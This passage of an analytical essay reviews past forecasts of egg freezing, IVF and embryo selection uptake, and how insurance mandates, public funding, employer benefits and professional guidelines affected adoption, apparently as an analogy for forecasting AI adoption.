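The 2017 count comes from Axios' *Egg freezing frees women from their biological clocks but isn't foolproof*. The 2018 count is less certain because its source, the business newsletter Fitt Insider, reports a total of more than 13,000 and a rise of 2,695% in a decade without saying which year it means. Applying that rise to the 475 women CCRM reports for 2009 gives about 13,300, which falls between the 2017 count and the 16,800 cycles of 2020. If the 2018 count was about 13,300, the forecast was 5.7 times too high, and growth from 2013 to 2018 averaged about 22% a year.

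In 2023, five years after the deadline, the number of egg-freezing cycles was 52% of the forecast number of women. Egg freezing made up less than a tenth of the 415,953 cycles that Berry's *The new SART data is out* reports for that year. If egg-freezing cycles keep growing at between 17% and 33% a year, the average rates for 2015–20 and 2020–23, they will pass the forecast figure of 76,000 between 2026 and 2028. Bartasi may then turn out to have been right about the level of demand but eight to ten years early, though anyone who built clinics to meet that demand in 2018 would still have been ruined.

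Bartasi had an obvious financial interest in the estimate, because her company, EggBanxx, was a broker that took a cut for every woman who froze her eggs through it. EggBanxx ran events with wine and a panel of doctors, and advertised packages of one, two or three cycles, with a single cycle at $5,400 to $8,300. Its parent company had just merged into a new business, Progyny, whose investors included the venture arm of Merck KGaA, a maker of fertility drugs. A forecast that 76,000 others will soon be freezing their eggs each year may reassure someone hesitating over an unfamiliar procedure. None of this shows that Bartasi disbelieved the estimate, and in the same article she conceded that doctors at her events had no good data on births.

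Fortune (2016) repeated the number and still credited EggBanxx, but changed its meaning. It wrote that 76,000 women "will have frozen their eggs" by 2018, which reads as a running total. If we fill in the missing years by assuming steady growth between the known counts, roughly 45,000 women had frozen their eggs from 2009 to the end of 2017, and 58,000 by the end of 2018. The altered forecast would have been too high by between a third and two-thirds, while the original was too high by a factor of nearly six.

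CCRM's *Empowerment Through Egg Freezing* gave prospective patients the same number for 2018, without naming a source or making clear whether it was a yearly figure or a running total. In July 2018, when the forecast year was half over, the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) used the number in a press release for its annual conference, *Partnership problems and not career planning mainly explain why women are freezing their eggs*. The release cites a fertility specialist at Yale as saying that there were around 5,000 cycles in 2013 and that 76,000 were predicted for 2018. It then treats this as a dramatic increase that clinicians had to respond to, although the 76,000 was originally a broker's estimate of the number of women, not cycles.

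A much better forecast got less attention. FertilityIQ, a website that reviews fertility clinics, told Axios that the market would grow 25% a year for the next two years. Starting from nearly 11,000 women in 2017, that gives about 17,000 for 2019. The actual number was probably around 15,000, halfway between the 2018 and 2020 counts. Growth then picked up, and from 2017 to 2023 it averaged 24% a year.

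### IVF for people who could conceive without it

Several forecasters have expected fertile couples to adopt IVF, which would raise its potential share of births from a small minority to a majority. Carl Djerassi, a chemist who helped develop the contraceptive pill, argued in a 2003 lecture, published as *Sex and reproduction* (2004), that people would freeze eggs and sperm when young, perhaps get sterilised, and later use IVF. He argued that fertile couples would choose IVF because it would let them screen their embryos.

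The lecture's only date for the separation of sex and fertilisation comes from a character in one of Djerassi's plays, a scientist who expects it "maybe in another thirty years or even earlier". The play was in print by 2000, so that points to about 2030. Djerassi himself said only that the separation would increasingly dominate reproduction in some of the richest countries. He correctly predicted that egg freezing would improve in time, but wrongly told his audience that the NHS would fully cover IVF for women under 40 within months. In 2024 the NHS paid for 28% of British IVF cycles, down from 35% in 2019, according to the HFEA.

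In a 2014 newspaper interview quoted by Progress Educational Trust, the charity behind BioNews, Djerassi said that by 2050 fertile women would account for more IVF fertilisations than "the current five million fertility-impaired ones". The charity's summary makes a different claim, that most women will conceive through IVF by 2050, and people often cite the interview that way. Five million was roughly the number of IVF babies born worldwide by 2014. If Djerassi meant a running total, his prediction needs only about 140,000 such fertilisations a year, averaged over 36 years, which is around 15% of the 900,000 IVF births a year that Lyne reports.

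On this reading, Djerassi's prediction could well come true, partly because of female same-sex couples and single women, whom he barely mentioned. They made up about 12% of British IVF patients in 2024, and many presumably have no fertility problem except the lack of sperm. But he also said that the vast majority of women choosing IVF would be fertile women who had frozen their eggs, and there is little sign of that. In 2016, two years after the interview, HFEA counted 178 British women using their own thawed eggs, fewer than one in 250 IVF patients.

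Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, made a more explicit forecast. In an interview about his book *The End of Sex and the Future of Human Reproduction* (2016), in Science Friday's *Forecasting the Revolution in Human Reproduction*, he guessed that within 20 to 40 years most people in countries with good health systems would conceive in clinics. His argument has several steps:

1. Scientists learn to make human eggs from skin cells, so women no longer need injections and egg collection.
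2. Each couple can then have about 100 embryos, and a laboratory reads the whole genome of each one.
3. The price falls to about $10,000 a baby, or $1 million for every 100 babies.
4. One or two of every 100 babies would otherwise have a serious genetic disease. Greely reckons that preventing a fifth of one such case saves $1 million, which implies a cost of $5 million per case.
5. Health systems therefore offer the procedure free, and most parents accept.

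The whole prediction depends on the first step. In 2016 Greely knew of nobody who had tried to make human eggs this way, though researchers had produced the cells that eggs develop from. Ten years later, IVF patients still go through the injections and egg collection. Greely himself called it "really insane" to predict the price of a medical procedure 20 to 40 years ahead.

Quartz's *By the year 2040, embryo selection could replace sex* makes a similar prediction without the new eggs. It relies on ordinary IVF getting cheaper, governments and insurers paying for it, and parents fearing that other people's children will have an advantage. The headline uses "most of us", but the opening paragraph predicts only that "large numbers" will conceive this way within 20 years. Axios' *Elective IVF gains traction. Doctors have concerns* (2025) reports that people who could conceive naturally but choose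 IVF to screen embryos are still a small share of IVF users.

### What half of births by 2050 would require

None of these deadlines has arrived, but we can work out how fast IVF would have to grow to meet them. Britain is the easiest test because its series is long. IVF accounted for 3.2% of births in 2024, so reaching 50% in 2050 would need a logit growth rate of:

(ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.032/0.968)) / 26 = (0 + 3.41) / 26 ≈ 0.13 a year

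The rate from 2004 to 2024 was 0.042, so growth would have to be about three times as fast. If the old rate continued instead, the logit in 2050 would be −3.41 + 26 × 0.042 ≈ −2.32, and the share would be:

1 / (1 + e^2.32) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

At that rate IVF would not reach half of British births until about 2105. The other deadlines need these rates:

| Half of British births by | Forecast it would satisfy | Logit growth rate needed |
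|---|---|---|
| 2036 | Greely, earliest date | 0.28 |
| 2040 | Quartz, headline | 0.21 |
| 2050 | Djerassi, as usually paraphrased | 0.13 |
| 2056 | Greely, latest date | 0.11 |

The 9% figure is based on a constant logit growth rate and a ceiling of 100%, both generous assumptions. With a ceiling of 10% of births, the same two data points give about 6.5% in 2050. Starting from the HFEA's alternative figure for 2004, one birth in 65, gives 8%. If the share grows only as fast as patient numbers, which have lately risen by 1% a year, it will be about 4%. A reasonable range is therefore 4% to 9%, provided IVF continues to serve roughly the same groups of people as now.

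Greely would object to that proviso, and he would be partly right. He is predicting a new use of IVF, and the growth curve for the old use cannot show whether a new one will take off. Egg freezing grew at 0.21 a year, so the rates in the table have a precedent in fertility medicine. But a new use starts from a small share of births. Suppose, for illustration, that fertile couples screening their embryos already accounted for one British birth in 2,000 in 2024. If that use grew as fast as egg freezing, it would reach about 10% of births by 2050. Adding the 9% from existing uses gives about a fifth of births, which would be an enormous change but still well short of half.

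### Two cautious forecasts about embryo selection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who researched the subject at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered the narrower question of what would happen if parents chose embryos for intelligence. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) concluded that the effects over the next 50 years might be significant but were unlikely to be drastic. The preprint's abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), gives almost the same conclusion. Both versions add that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes. Greely's forecast also depends on this technology.

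This prediction cannot be checked against a register, because it concerns the effect on human abilities and gives no number of users. Estimates so far support its cautious half. *Embryo selection for intelligence* (Branwen, 2016) models a real IVF cycle, including failed thaws, failed transfers and miscarriages, and estimates a gain of 0.39 to 0.68 IQ points using the genetic predictors of the time. If every American IVF patient had selected embryos this way in 2024, the average IQ of all American babies born that year would have risen by about 0.02 points. Better predictors would raise the gain, but the small number of IVF births would still limit the effect on the average.

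Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, also made one of the few forecasts that set an upper limit on uptake. Branwen doubted that simple embryo selection could ever exceed about 10% of the US population, because it requires IVF and IVF is too onerous for most people. (The essay dates from January 2016, but the current text mentions a birth in 2020, so this remark may be later.)

Branwen's doubt that embryo selection will ever pass 10% of births looks sound so far. IVF accounted for 2.0% of American babies in 2018, according to CDC's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance*, and 2.6% in 2023, according to ASRM. Only some of the embryos had any genetic test, and far fewer were tested for intelligence. Even if every IVF patient selected embryos, the share would not pass 10% until about 2050 at IVF's recent growth rate of 5% a year. However, a claim about what can "ever" happen has no deadline,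 so it can be disproved but never confirmed. In Australia, IVF already accounts for more than 6% of births, which suggests that 10% is not a hard limit for IVF itself.

### Forecasts that were too low

Underestimates are harder to find and less clear-cut. Medical Xpress' *More than 8 million babies born from IVF since the world's first* (2018) describes a study that estimated the world's need for advanced fertility treatment at about 1,500 cycles a year per million people. Denmark and Belgium were by then each providing more than 2,500. As a guide to how much treatment people would use if they could get it, the estimate was at least 40% too low. But it was an estimate of need, and people cited it to show that most European countries were providing too little treatment. Some of the Danish and Belgian cycles may also have gone to foreign patients. The United States provided 435,426 cycles in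 2022 for a population of about 333 million, or roughly 1,300 per million.

Experts also underestimated how many IVF babies had already been born. The 2018 announcement put the total at over 8 million, but the later study that Lyne describes estimated 10 to 13 million for the same period, which is between a quarter and three-fifths higher. Georgina Chambers, one of the study's lead authors, explains in Medianet (2025) that researchers had estimated each year's births but had never added up the whole period using a consistent method that allowed for missing data. Forecasts that start from an undercount like this are usually too low as well.

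*A demographic projection of the contribution of assisted reproductive technologies to world population growth* (2018) comes closest to reporting that predictions were generally too low. Its abstract says that the number of people conceived with this help had grown "much faster than expected" and was approaching 0.1% of the world's population. The abstract does not say who expected slower growth or how much they expected, so there is no earlier figure to check against the counts. The later recount put the share at 0.13% to 0.17% by 2018.

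Science Museum's *IVF from 6 million test tube babies to 400 million by 2100* reports demographers' projection that 400 million people, or 3% of humanity, could owe their existence to IVF by 2100, including the descendants of IVF babies. IVF births at today's pace would add only about 70 million people by then, so the rest would have to come from a faster pace of IVF births and from IVF babies' descendants, most of them conceived without IVF. The projection could come true even if IVF adoption did not increase.

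### Which predictions survive

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane: first baby grown outside the womb | 1923 | 1951 | Has not happened |
| Haldane: 60,000 such babies a year in France | 1923 | 1968 | None |
| Djerassi: full NHS cover for women under 40 | 2003 | Within months | NHS paid for 28% of cycles in 2024 |
| Djerassi: over 5 million IVF fertilisations among fertile women | 2014 | 2050 | Open, and plausible as a running total |
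| Shulman and Bostrom: effects significant but not drastic | 2014 | About 2064 | Open; effects negligible so far |
| Bartasi: 76,000 US women a year freezing eggs | 2015 | 2018 | About 13,300 |
| Greely: most people conceive in clinics | 2016 | 2036 to 2056 | Open; needs at least 2.5 times IVF's past growth rate |
| Branwen: embryo selection stays below about 10% | 2016 or later | None | Holding; all US IVF is 2.8% of births |
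| FertilityIQ: egg freezing grows 25% a year | After the 2017 count | Two years | Slightly high |
| Quartz: embryo selection replaces sex for most | Undated | 2040 | Open; needs five times IVF's past growth rate |

This table is weak evidence that people overestimate new fertility technologies, because it is a poor sample of what they predicted. Someone who in 1990 expected IVF to grow by 3% or 4% a year was about right, but nobody has a reason to remember that forecast. Editors and lecturers repeat the startling forecasts, so a search decades later finds those. Retelling can also make a forecast bolder, as it did with Djerassi's.

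The forecasts are also not independent of one another. Those from Djerassi, Greely and the Quartz article all depend on the idea that fertile couples will choose IVF to screen their embryos, so they will all fail if that idea is wrong. Only five of the ten forecasts have reached their deadlines, and two of those five belong to Haldane's imaginary student. A fair test would score every forecast from a source that issues them routinely, such as a health service planning its budget or a market research firm.

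The errors also show a more limited pattern: they differ according to whose behaviour was being predicted, regardless of how many high or low forecasts happened to survive. The overestimate of egg freezing was about people with no present medical need, and the forecasts furthest ahead of the current trend also depend on such people accepting IVF. The underestimates were about infertile people, who used more treatment than experts thought they needed. There are too few cases to call this a rule, but the burden of treatment is a plausible explanation, because weeks of injections deter people who have an easier way to have a child much more than people who have no other way.

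Embryo testing fits the same pattern. Its growth came from ordinary IVF patients adding a test to treatment they were already having, and by 2021 half of American embryo transfers involved testing. Some of the boldest forecasts were about fertile couples using it to choose their children's traits, but none in the table gave a figure for how many ordinary IVF patients would add a test.

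## Natural experiments in price: insurance, public funding and employer benefits

Some people avoid IVF because of the weeks of injections, and others because of the cost. *Impact of in vitro fertilization state mandates for third party insurance coverage* cites an ASRM estimate of $12,400 for an average American cycle and other estimates of $20,000 to $25,000. A subsidy can remove the cost but not the injections, so a forecaster needs to separate the two deterrents.

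Comparing insured patients with uninsured ones would not isolate the effect of price. People who expect to need IVF may pick an employer or a policy that covers it, so they would use more treatment even if price made no difference. A change in the law avoids this problem because it changes the price for everyone it covers, whether or not they were planning on IVF, without changing the treatment.

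Use might have risen anyway, so researchers also need a region that the change did not affect. Suppose that use rises from 1.0 to 2.5 cycles per 1,000 women in a state that starts requiring insurance, and from 1.0 to 1.6 in a neighbouring state that does not. The neighbour's rise of 0.6 is an estimate of what would have happened without the law, so the law's estimated effect is the remaining 0.9. This works only if the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A programme that starts and then stops, as Quebec's did after 2010, is a better test, because an existing trend is unlikely to reverse just when the funding ends.

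### American insurance mandates

An insurance mandate is a law that requires health insurers to cover fertility treatment, or at least to offer a policy that does. Maryland passed the first one for IVF in 1985. By 2022, 20 states had a fertility mandate of some kind, and ten were "comprehensive", meaning they required insurers to cover IVF with few restrictions.

*Insurance coverage and outcomes of in vitro fertilization* (Jain, Harlow and Hornstein, 2002) compared 360 clinics' reports for 1998. States that required complete cover had 3.35 embryo transfers per 1,000 women of reproductive age, against 1.46 in states that required partial cover and 1.21 in states that required none. The rate was therefore 2.8 times as high with complete cover as with no requirement, but only a fifth higher with partial cover. Twenty years later the gap was similar. States requiring comprehensive cover had 6.2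 cycles per 1,000 women aged 25 to 44, 2.3 times the rate of 2.7 elsewhere.

Both comparisons are snapshots, and the states with generous laws may have used more IVF before they passed them. *Mandated Health Insurance Benefits and the Utilization and Outcomes of Infertility Treatments* (Bundorf, Henne and Baker, 2007) followed clinics from 1991 to 2001 and estimated that use was nearly double under comprehensive mandates, but found no sign that weaker mandates had any effect. *The effects of insurance mandates on choices and outcomes in infertility treatment* (Hamilton and McManus, 2012) reached much the same conclusion with data for 1995 to 2003. But clinic records of this kind begin after most of the early mandates, so Bundorf and colleagues could not properly compare use before and after, and they call their results on use tentative.

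The researchers could do such an analysis for births because their birth certificate data went back to 1981. Comprehensive mandates raised deliveries by 4% among women aged 35 to 39, with no clear increase at other ages. Across women aged 30 to 44, they estimated 1,867 extra deliveries and 4,824 extra cycles a year. That is 0.39 deliveries per extra cycle, compared with an average of 0.23 per cycle at the time. At that average rate, the extra cycles would explain only about 1,100 of the extra deliveries. The rest may have come from cheaper treatments that the mandates also covered, or from error in either estimate.

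Bitler and Schmidt (2012), in *Utilization of Infertility Treatments*, solved the timing problem by using a household survey from 1982, 1988, 1995 and 2002, covering the years before most insurance mandates. They expected the laws to matter most for women aged 30 or over with some college education, who are more likely both to need treatment and to have private insurance. They found no significant effect across all women, but in that group mandates raised the share who had ever sought medical help to get pregnant by 4.1 percentage points, from a base of 17.0%.

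The survey also showed no effect of mandates on IVF use, but it was too imprecise to contradict the clinic studies. Only 0.5% of the older, educated women in states without mandates had ever used IVF, and the margin of error was about 0.4 percentage points either way, so IVF use in this group could have nearly doubled without the survey detecting it.

Clinic data allowed a before-and-after comparison for two later mandates, in New Jersey (2001) and Connecticut (2005). According to the review of state mandates, use rose more in those states than in states without mandates between 1996 and 2013. So the direction of the effect is well established, but its size is much less certain.

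One reason for doubt is that the mandates reach so few people. A federal law of 1974 exempts employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance. Bitler and Schmidt estimate that in 2003 the fertility mandates applied to firms with 14% to 19% of the Americans who had insurance through a private employer. About 47% of the population lived in a mandate state, so even there the laws reached only some 30% to 40% of these workers. If 35% of potential patients got cheaper treatment and nobody else changed their behaviour, total use could reach 2.3 times its old level only if use among the 35% rose to:

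(2.3 − 0.65) / 0.35 ≈ 4.7 times its old level

That would be a huge response, so part of the gap between the states probably has other causes. For example, some exempt employers may have voluntarily matched the mandated cover, and some of these states may already have had higher demand.

Insurance also pays for more attempts by the same people. *Insurance coverage for IVF increases chance of having baby* (Sauerwein, 2017) reports that insured patients are more likely to eventually have a baby, mainly because many uninsured patients cannot afford a second try. The number of cycles therefore rises by more than the number of patients.

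### Germany, Japan and Britain

Germany reduced public coverage of IVF in 2004, when it began charging publicly insured patients half the cost. Bitler and Schmidt report that Connolly and colleagues compared use before and after the change and estimated a price elasticity of −0.36, meaning that a 1% rise in price reduces use by 0.36%.

Economists would call that a weak response, but the label is misleading here. A rise from zero is infinitely large in percentage terms, so the calculation needs a convention. The usual one measures each change against the average of the old and new values, which makes the price rise 200%. If Connolly and colleagues used it, the ratio of new use to old was:

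(1 − 0.36) / (1 + 0.36) ≈ 0.47

Treatment would then have fallen by just over half, a large drop for a clinic. However, the estimate doesn't include a comparison with a region unaffected by the charge. Patients who expected the charge may also have started treatment early, which would raise the "before" figure and lower the "after" one.

Japan moved the other way in April 2022, when national insurance began to pay 70% of the cost of up to six cycles for women under 40 and three for those aged 40 to 42. The number of patients rose by only about 4% overall, and by 22.9% among those aged 25 to 34, according to *IVF is quietly reshaping birth rates in rich countries*, an unsigned review of national registries. The review presents Japan's change as the clearest modern evidence that public funding changes behaviour, but the number of patients outside that age group must have fallen unless the group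 made up less than about a sixth of all patients.

The jump among younger patients fits a price effect, since they usually have less money. Japan already subsidised IVF before 2022, so the price fell by much less than 70% for some patients, which makes the small overall change less surprising. But the reform covered the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected region for comparison.

Japan's share of births from IVF is also a poor guide to the reform's effect, because most of the rise came before the new cover. The share rose from 2.7% in 2010 to roughly 10% in 2022 and 11.7% in 2023, but hardly any babies born in 2022 could have come from treatment that began after the cover started in April. From 2010 to 2022 the logit growth rate was about 0.12 a year, nearly three times the British rate, though a steep fall in total births accounts for some of that.

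In Britain, patient numbers held up even as the NHS-funded share of IVF cycles fell from 35% in 2019 to 28% in 2024, but the shift was too small to show that price matters little to British patients. Seven in every 100 cycles moved from free to paid. If half of those had never taken place, in line with the German estimate, total treatment would have been only 3.5% lower, a drop that four years of growth at 1% a year would offset.

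The people now paying may not be those who lost funding, either. The number of single patients and female same-sex couples has grown quickly, and they could have replaced couples who gave up. Comparing nations within the United Kingdom would be a better test. Over the same period, according to HFEA, the NHS-funded share rose from 40% to 50% in Northern Ireland and fell from 62% to 54% in Scotland, so a price effect should have raised patient numbers in Northern Ireland and lowered them in Scotland.

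### Why self-paying patients buy more embryo testing

American patients who pay for IVF themselves seem more likely to add optional extras than those whose insurance covers it. In *State-Mandated Insurance Coverage and Preimplantation Genetic Testing in the United States* (2022), Bronwyn Bedrick and colleagues analysed 301,465 cycles from 2014 to 2016 and found that cycles in states with mandated insurance coverage were 31% less likely to include preimplantation genetic testing (PGT) than cycles in other states.

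Accounts of this study conflict. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported that testing "increased significantly in states without mandated insurance coverage". The study's abstract gives the increase for the whole country, from 17% of cycles in 2014 to 34% in 2016, and compares the two groups of states by their level of testing, not its growth. The news report also swapped the two groups' shares. Testing took place in 19.6% of cycles in states with mandates and 28.8% in states without them. The review of state mandates gives the second figure as 27.6%, but 28.8% fits the study's ratio better.

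Emily Jungheim, one of the researchers, told the outlet she had expected less testing where patients were already paying for IVF. At least two things could explain why she found more.

One is wealth. Where insurance doesn't cover IVF, only people with money get treated, and they can also afford PGT. No state required insurers to cover PGT, so an IVF mandate brought in less wealthy patients without helping them pay for it.

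The other is that a failed attempt costs patients more when they have to pay for the next one, so a test that clinics present as a way to pick the best embryo looks like better value, whether or not it works. Self-paying patients also take more risks to succeed the first time. *Association of State Insurance Mandates for Fertility Treatment With Multiple Embryo Transfer* (Bedrick, Nickel and colleagues, 2023) used the same registry and found that 55.4% of fresh transfers of untested embryos in mandate states used a single embryo, compared with 38.8% elsewhere. Patients who had more than one embryo transferred accepted a higher chance of twins or triplets in return for a better chance of a baby.

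Fear of failure can't be the only explanation, though. Cycles in mandate states were also 56% less likely to use PGT to choose a child's sex for non-medical reasons. Choosing the sex doesn't make the treatment more likely to succeed, so wealth explains that result more easily than fear of failure does.

The lower share also doesn't mean that mandates reduced the number of tests. If IVF use was at least 1.5 times as high in the mandate states as elsewhere, they had more tested cycles per woman. The ratio was 2.3 for states with comprehensive mandates in 2018, but Bedrick's mandate group also included states with weaker laws, so it isn't clear which group had more tests per woman. For a forecaster, this means that a subsidy for a basic product can lower the share of its users who buy an extra while raising the number who do.

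### Employer benefits and federal measures

Facebook and Apple made headlines in 2014 by offering to pay for employees to freeze their eggs. It is hard to say how much difference such benefits have made, because published national counts do not separate patients whose employers paid, and firms do not offer benefits at random. Bitler and Schmidt point out that an employer may offer fertility cover to attract workers who value it. Some of those workers would have frozen their eggs anyway.

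The timing of growth is only weak evidence of whether employer benefits increased egg freezing. American egg freezing grew much more slowly from 2013 to 2015 than in the four years before, so the first announcements did not set off an immediate surge. Growth picked up after 2020, but many things could have caused that. Over a longer period, the number of patients grew at almost the same rate in the United States as in Britain, where employers pay for much less of people's health care. If company benefits were the main cause of the growth, the American rate should have been noticeably higher. A convincing estimate would compare the change in egg freezing among employees at a firm that introduced the benefit with the change over the same period at a similar firm that never did.

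Recent federal measures are also too new to judge:

- From 2025, the health programme for federal employees, which covers 8 million people, had to offer at least two plans with IVF cover in every state and pay for the drugs for up to three cycles, according to Capstone's *Fertility Market Gets Boost From Trump Administration Guidance*.
- In October 2025 the government announced a deal with the drug maker EMD Serono for an 84% discount on three fertility drugs, starting in January 2026, according to the unsigned review of registries.

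Neither measure requires private insurers to cover IVF. The latest national counts are for 2024, before either took effect, and ASRM did not publish them until 2026. With the same two-year lag, the first figures for a full year of cheaper drugs will appear in 2028.

Federal employees choose their own plan, so people who want IVF can move into one that covers it, and heavy use in those plans would partly reflect who joined. The drug discount is a better test because it is open to people whatever their insurance, but it applies nationwide, so there is no unaffected region to compare with.

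We can make a rough guess at its effect from a comparison of countries by Chambers and colleagues, which the review of state mandates summarises. Use was 3.2% higher for each 1% of annual disposable income by which the price of a cycle was lower. If a household with a disposable income of $60,000 a year saves $2,000 on drugs (both figures are invented), the saving is 3.3% of its income, and the expected rise in use is 1.032^3.3 − 1, or about 11%. A rise of that size would benefit the people concerned, but it would be hard to detect in a series that already grows by several per cent a year.

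### Uptake when the price is nearly gone

Many chatbots have a free version, so the most useful fertility systems for forecasting AI adoption are those where patients pay almost nothing. The table uses figures from *IVF is quietly reshaping birth rates in rich countries* and includes the United States for comparison.

| Country | Patient's cost for a funded cycle | Funded cycles | IVF's share of births |
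|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Nothing | 3, raised to 6 in late 2024 | 8.5% (2020–22) |
| Belgium | About €170 | 6 | 5.8% (2019) |
| Israel | About $100 | No overall limit, up to two children | 5.0% (2019) |
| Sweden | Nothing | 3 | 3.5% to 4.0% (2020) |
| France | Nothing | 4 | 3.6% (2019) |
| United States | $15,000 or more | Depends on insurance | 2.2% (2020) |

The IVF share of births in the five low-cost countries is between 1.6 and 3.9 times the American share. The median is Israel, at 2.3 times, which happens to match the gap between American states with and without comprehensive mandates. Adding Norway (3.5%) and Finland (4.0%), where patients also pay little, would lower the median to 1.8. Nearly free IVF therefore seems to go with roughly double the American share of births.

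Chambers and colleagues' result would predict a larger effect. Their earlier comparison put the cost of an American cycle at 50% of annual disposable income, the highest of the developed countries they studied. Cutting that to zero would multiply use by 1.032^50, or 4.8. In none of the low-cost countries is IVF's share of births that far above the American share, so the formula probably does not hold for such a large change.

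Israel comes closer if we count cycles. It provides over 5,700 cycles a year per million people, about six times the American rate of 922 that the unsigned review uses, but IVF's share of births is little more than double the American share. Women over 40, for whom each attempt is much less likely to work, account for roughly a third of Israeli cycles. Israelis also have many more children than Americans, which lowers IVF's share. When treatment is almost free, people keep trying longer, and attempts rise by far more than the number of families who succeed.

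Price also leaves much of the difference between countries unexplained. According to the unsigned review, generous funding puts countries at 5% of births or above, but its figure for France, one of its own examples, is 3.6%. Japanese patients still pay 30% of the cost, yet Japan's share is more than twice Belgium's. The review also describes a 2013 European analysis in *Human Reproduction*, in which the level of funding was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for rules on age, marital status and sexual orientation. With so few countries to compare, this doesn't prove that funding is unimportant, but it does mean that ranking countries by price alone will exaggerate the effect of price.

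Subsidies do not remove the injections, the sedation, the time off work or the risk that treatment fails. In Britain, most transferred embryos still do not lead to a birth. Lower prices can reduce the average success rate by drawing in people with poorer odds. Bundorf and colleagues found about 25% fewer births per cycle in US states with comprehensive insurance mandates, and thought the mix of patients was the most likely reason.

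It is difficult to say how many people avoid IVF because of burdens other than price, such as the injections and frequent scans. In a 2005 survey of fertility patients in Massachusetts, where insurers had to cover IVF, nearly half had an advanced degree, against 12.4% of the state's population, and 60% had household incomes above $100,000, against 17.7%. Some poorer women were missing because they had no private insurance. Others may have been insured but unable to leave work every few days for scans, and the survey doesn't separate the two groups. The low-cost countries fund IVF mainly as a treatment for infertility, so their uptake is weak evidence of whether fertile couples would put up with the injections if somebody else paid.

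There also have to be enough clinics. Nearly a quarter of Americans live in areas without access to IVF, mostly rural ones, and insurance is of little use to someone who lives hours from the nearest laboratory. But supply does respond to demand. In 2018 the comprehensive states had 31% more clinics per woman than other states, and each clinic performed 79% more cycles. Together these account for the whole 2.3-fold difference in use, with about two-thirds of it coming from busier clinics. More clinics can also bring prices down. Hamilton and McManus found that competition between clinics increased access about as much as insurance mandates did, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Olin School of Business professors examine the economics of infertility treatments*.

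Bundorf and colleagues found that comprehensive mandates made use grow faster over several years rather than jump all at once, perhaps because clinics take time to hire embryologists and build laboratories. If cheaper treatment doubles IVF's share of births over ten years, it adds about ln(2)/10, or 0.07, to the yearly logit growth rate. That would raise the American IVF rate from 0.05 to about 0.12 for a decade, still well below the 0.20 for egg freezing, which most patients paid for themselves.

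## Changes in law and professional rules

Rules can determine whether anyone may have a treatment, whereas subsidies change what it costs. Governments can ban a treatment, require clinics to get a licence before offering it, or limit who may receive it. Professional societies can publish guidance, which doctors usually follow even though courts don't enforce it. Each rule change has a date, so we can check whether adoption sped up or slowed down afterwards.

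### The end of the "experimental" label

The best-known change was only a guideline, *Mature oocyte cryopreservation* (2013), in which ASRM stopped calling egg freezing experimental. It appeared online on 22 October 2012 and in print the following January. Writers often date the egg-freezing market from this change. *From Embryos to Adults*, for example, links the growing popularity of egg freezing to the removal of the experimental label, but it also reports a sevenfold rise in American users between 2009 and 2013, and more than three of those four years came before the change.

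The guideline was also more cautious than its reputation suggests. It recommended egg freezing for patients facing chemotherapy, but found too little evidence to recommend it to healthy women worried about age, and warned that marketing it to them might give "false hope". ASRM's ethics committee did not call elective freezing ethically permissible until 2018, according to *Reconsideration of the safety and effectiveness of human oocyte cryopreservation* (Kwan, 2023).

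American growth slowed after the label went. SART's registry recorded 2,925 egg-freezing cycles in 2012, nearly all of them before the announcement, and 8,828 in 2016. According to *A major increase in oocyte cryopreservation cycles in the USA* (2021), cycles rose by 880% between 2010 and 2016, which puts the 2010 count at about 8,828 / 9.8 ≈ 900. The yearly growth rates are therefore:

- 2010 to 2012: (2,925 / 900)^(1/2) − 1 ≈ 80%
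- 2012 to 2016: (8,828 / 2,925)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 32%

The early counts are probably incomplete, which would exaggerate the first rate. Percentage growth also tends to fall as a market gets bigger, and the number of cycles added each year rose from about 1,000 before the change to nearly 1,500 after it. Perhaps growth would have slowed more if ASRM had kept the label.

Other countries give some idea of what would have happened without the American announcement, because ASRM's guidance does not bind their clinics. Growth in British egg freezing also slowed, from 41% a year in 2010–13 to 26% in 2013–16. Cycles in Australia and New Zealand rose by 311% between 2010 and 2015, or 33% a year. Foreign doctors read American guidelines, so the comparisons are imperfect, but egg freezing could clearly grow quickly without an American announcement.

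The later growth in egg freezing doesn't fit ASRM's announcements either. Cycles rose from 6,090 in 2014 to 17,805 in 2019, or 24% a year, according to Kwan's figures from SART. Growth was fastest in 2018, the year of the ethics opinion, at 35%, but it fell back to 21% in 2019, the first full year after the opinion.

Long-run totals don't show any of this. Colino (2023) reports a 33-fold increase between 2009 and 2019, an average of 42% a year, but growth had been well below that since 2013. Klein (2025) reports a 250% increase between 2017 and 2021. SART's counts for those years are 10,955 and 24,560, only a 124% increase, so Klein's figure may be a 2.5-fold multiple mistaken for an increase.

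### The label and the freezing method

Vitrification, the faster freezing method, is a more likely cause of the early boom. *The Human Oocyte Preservation Experience (HOPE) Registry* dates its first reported use on human eggs to 1999 and attributes its wider use to an improved protocol in 2005. ASRM dropped the "experimental" label seven years later, once trials had compared vitrified eggs with fresh ones.

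Many clinics offered egg freezing before the rules changed. MDedge's *Egg Cryopreservation Is Now Widely Available* describes a survey from about 2009 by Briana Rudick and colleagues, to which 282 of 442 American clinics replied. Of those, 143 already offered egg freezing and had done so for an average of 2.4 years, so the typical clinic started soon after the better protocol appeared. About 64% of the 143, or roughly 92 clinics, offered it electively. That is at least a fifth of the 442, even if none of the clinics that didn't reply offered it.

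At the time, ASRM held that clinics should not offer egg freezing to healthy women to put off the effects of age, and should freeze eggs only under a research protocol with ethical oversight. It had softened this position slightly in 2008 by setting out what elective patients should be told before they consented. The guidance evidently did not stop clinics that wanted to sell the procedure. It may have held back more cautious ones, since more than half of the clinics that did not yet offer egg freezing planned to start. Removing the "experimental" label would have spared them the research paperwork and made it harder for an insurer or employer to refuse to pay on those grounds.

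The effects of permission and technology are easier to separate in Britain, where permission came before an effective method and did very little by itself. The HFEA first let patients use frozen eggs in treatment in 2000, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Egg freezing in the UK* (2020). Fourteen years later, only about 700 British patients a year were freezing their eggs.

### Britain's 55-year storage limit

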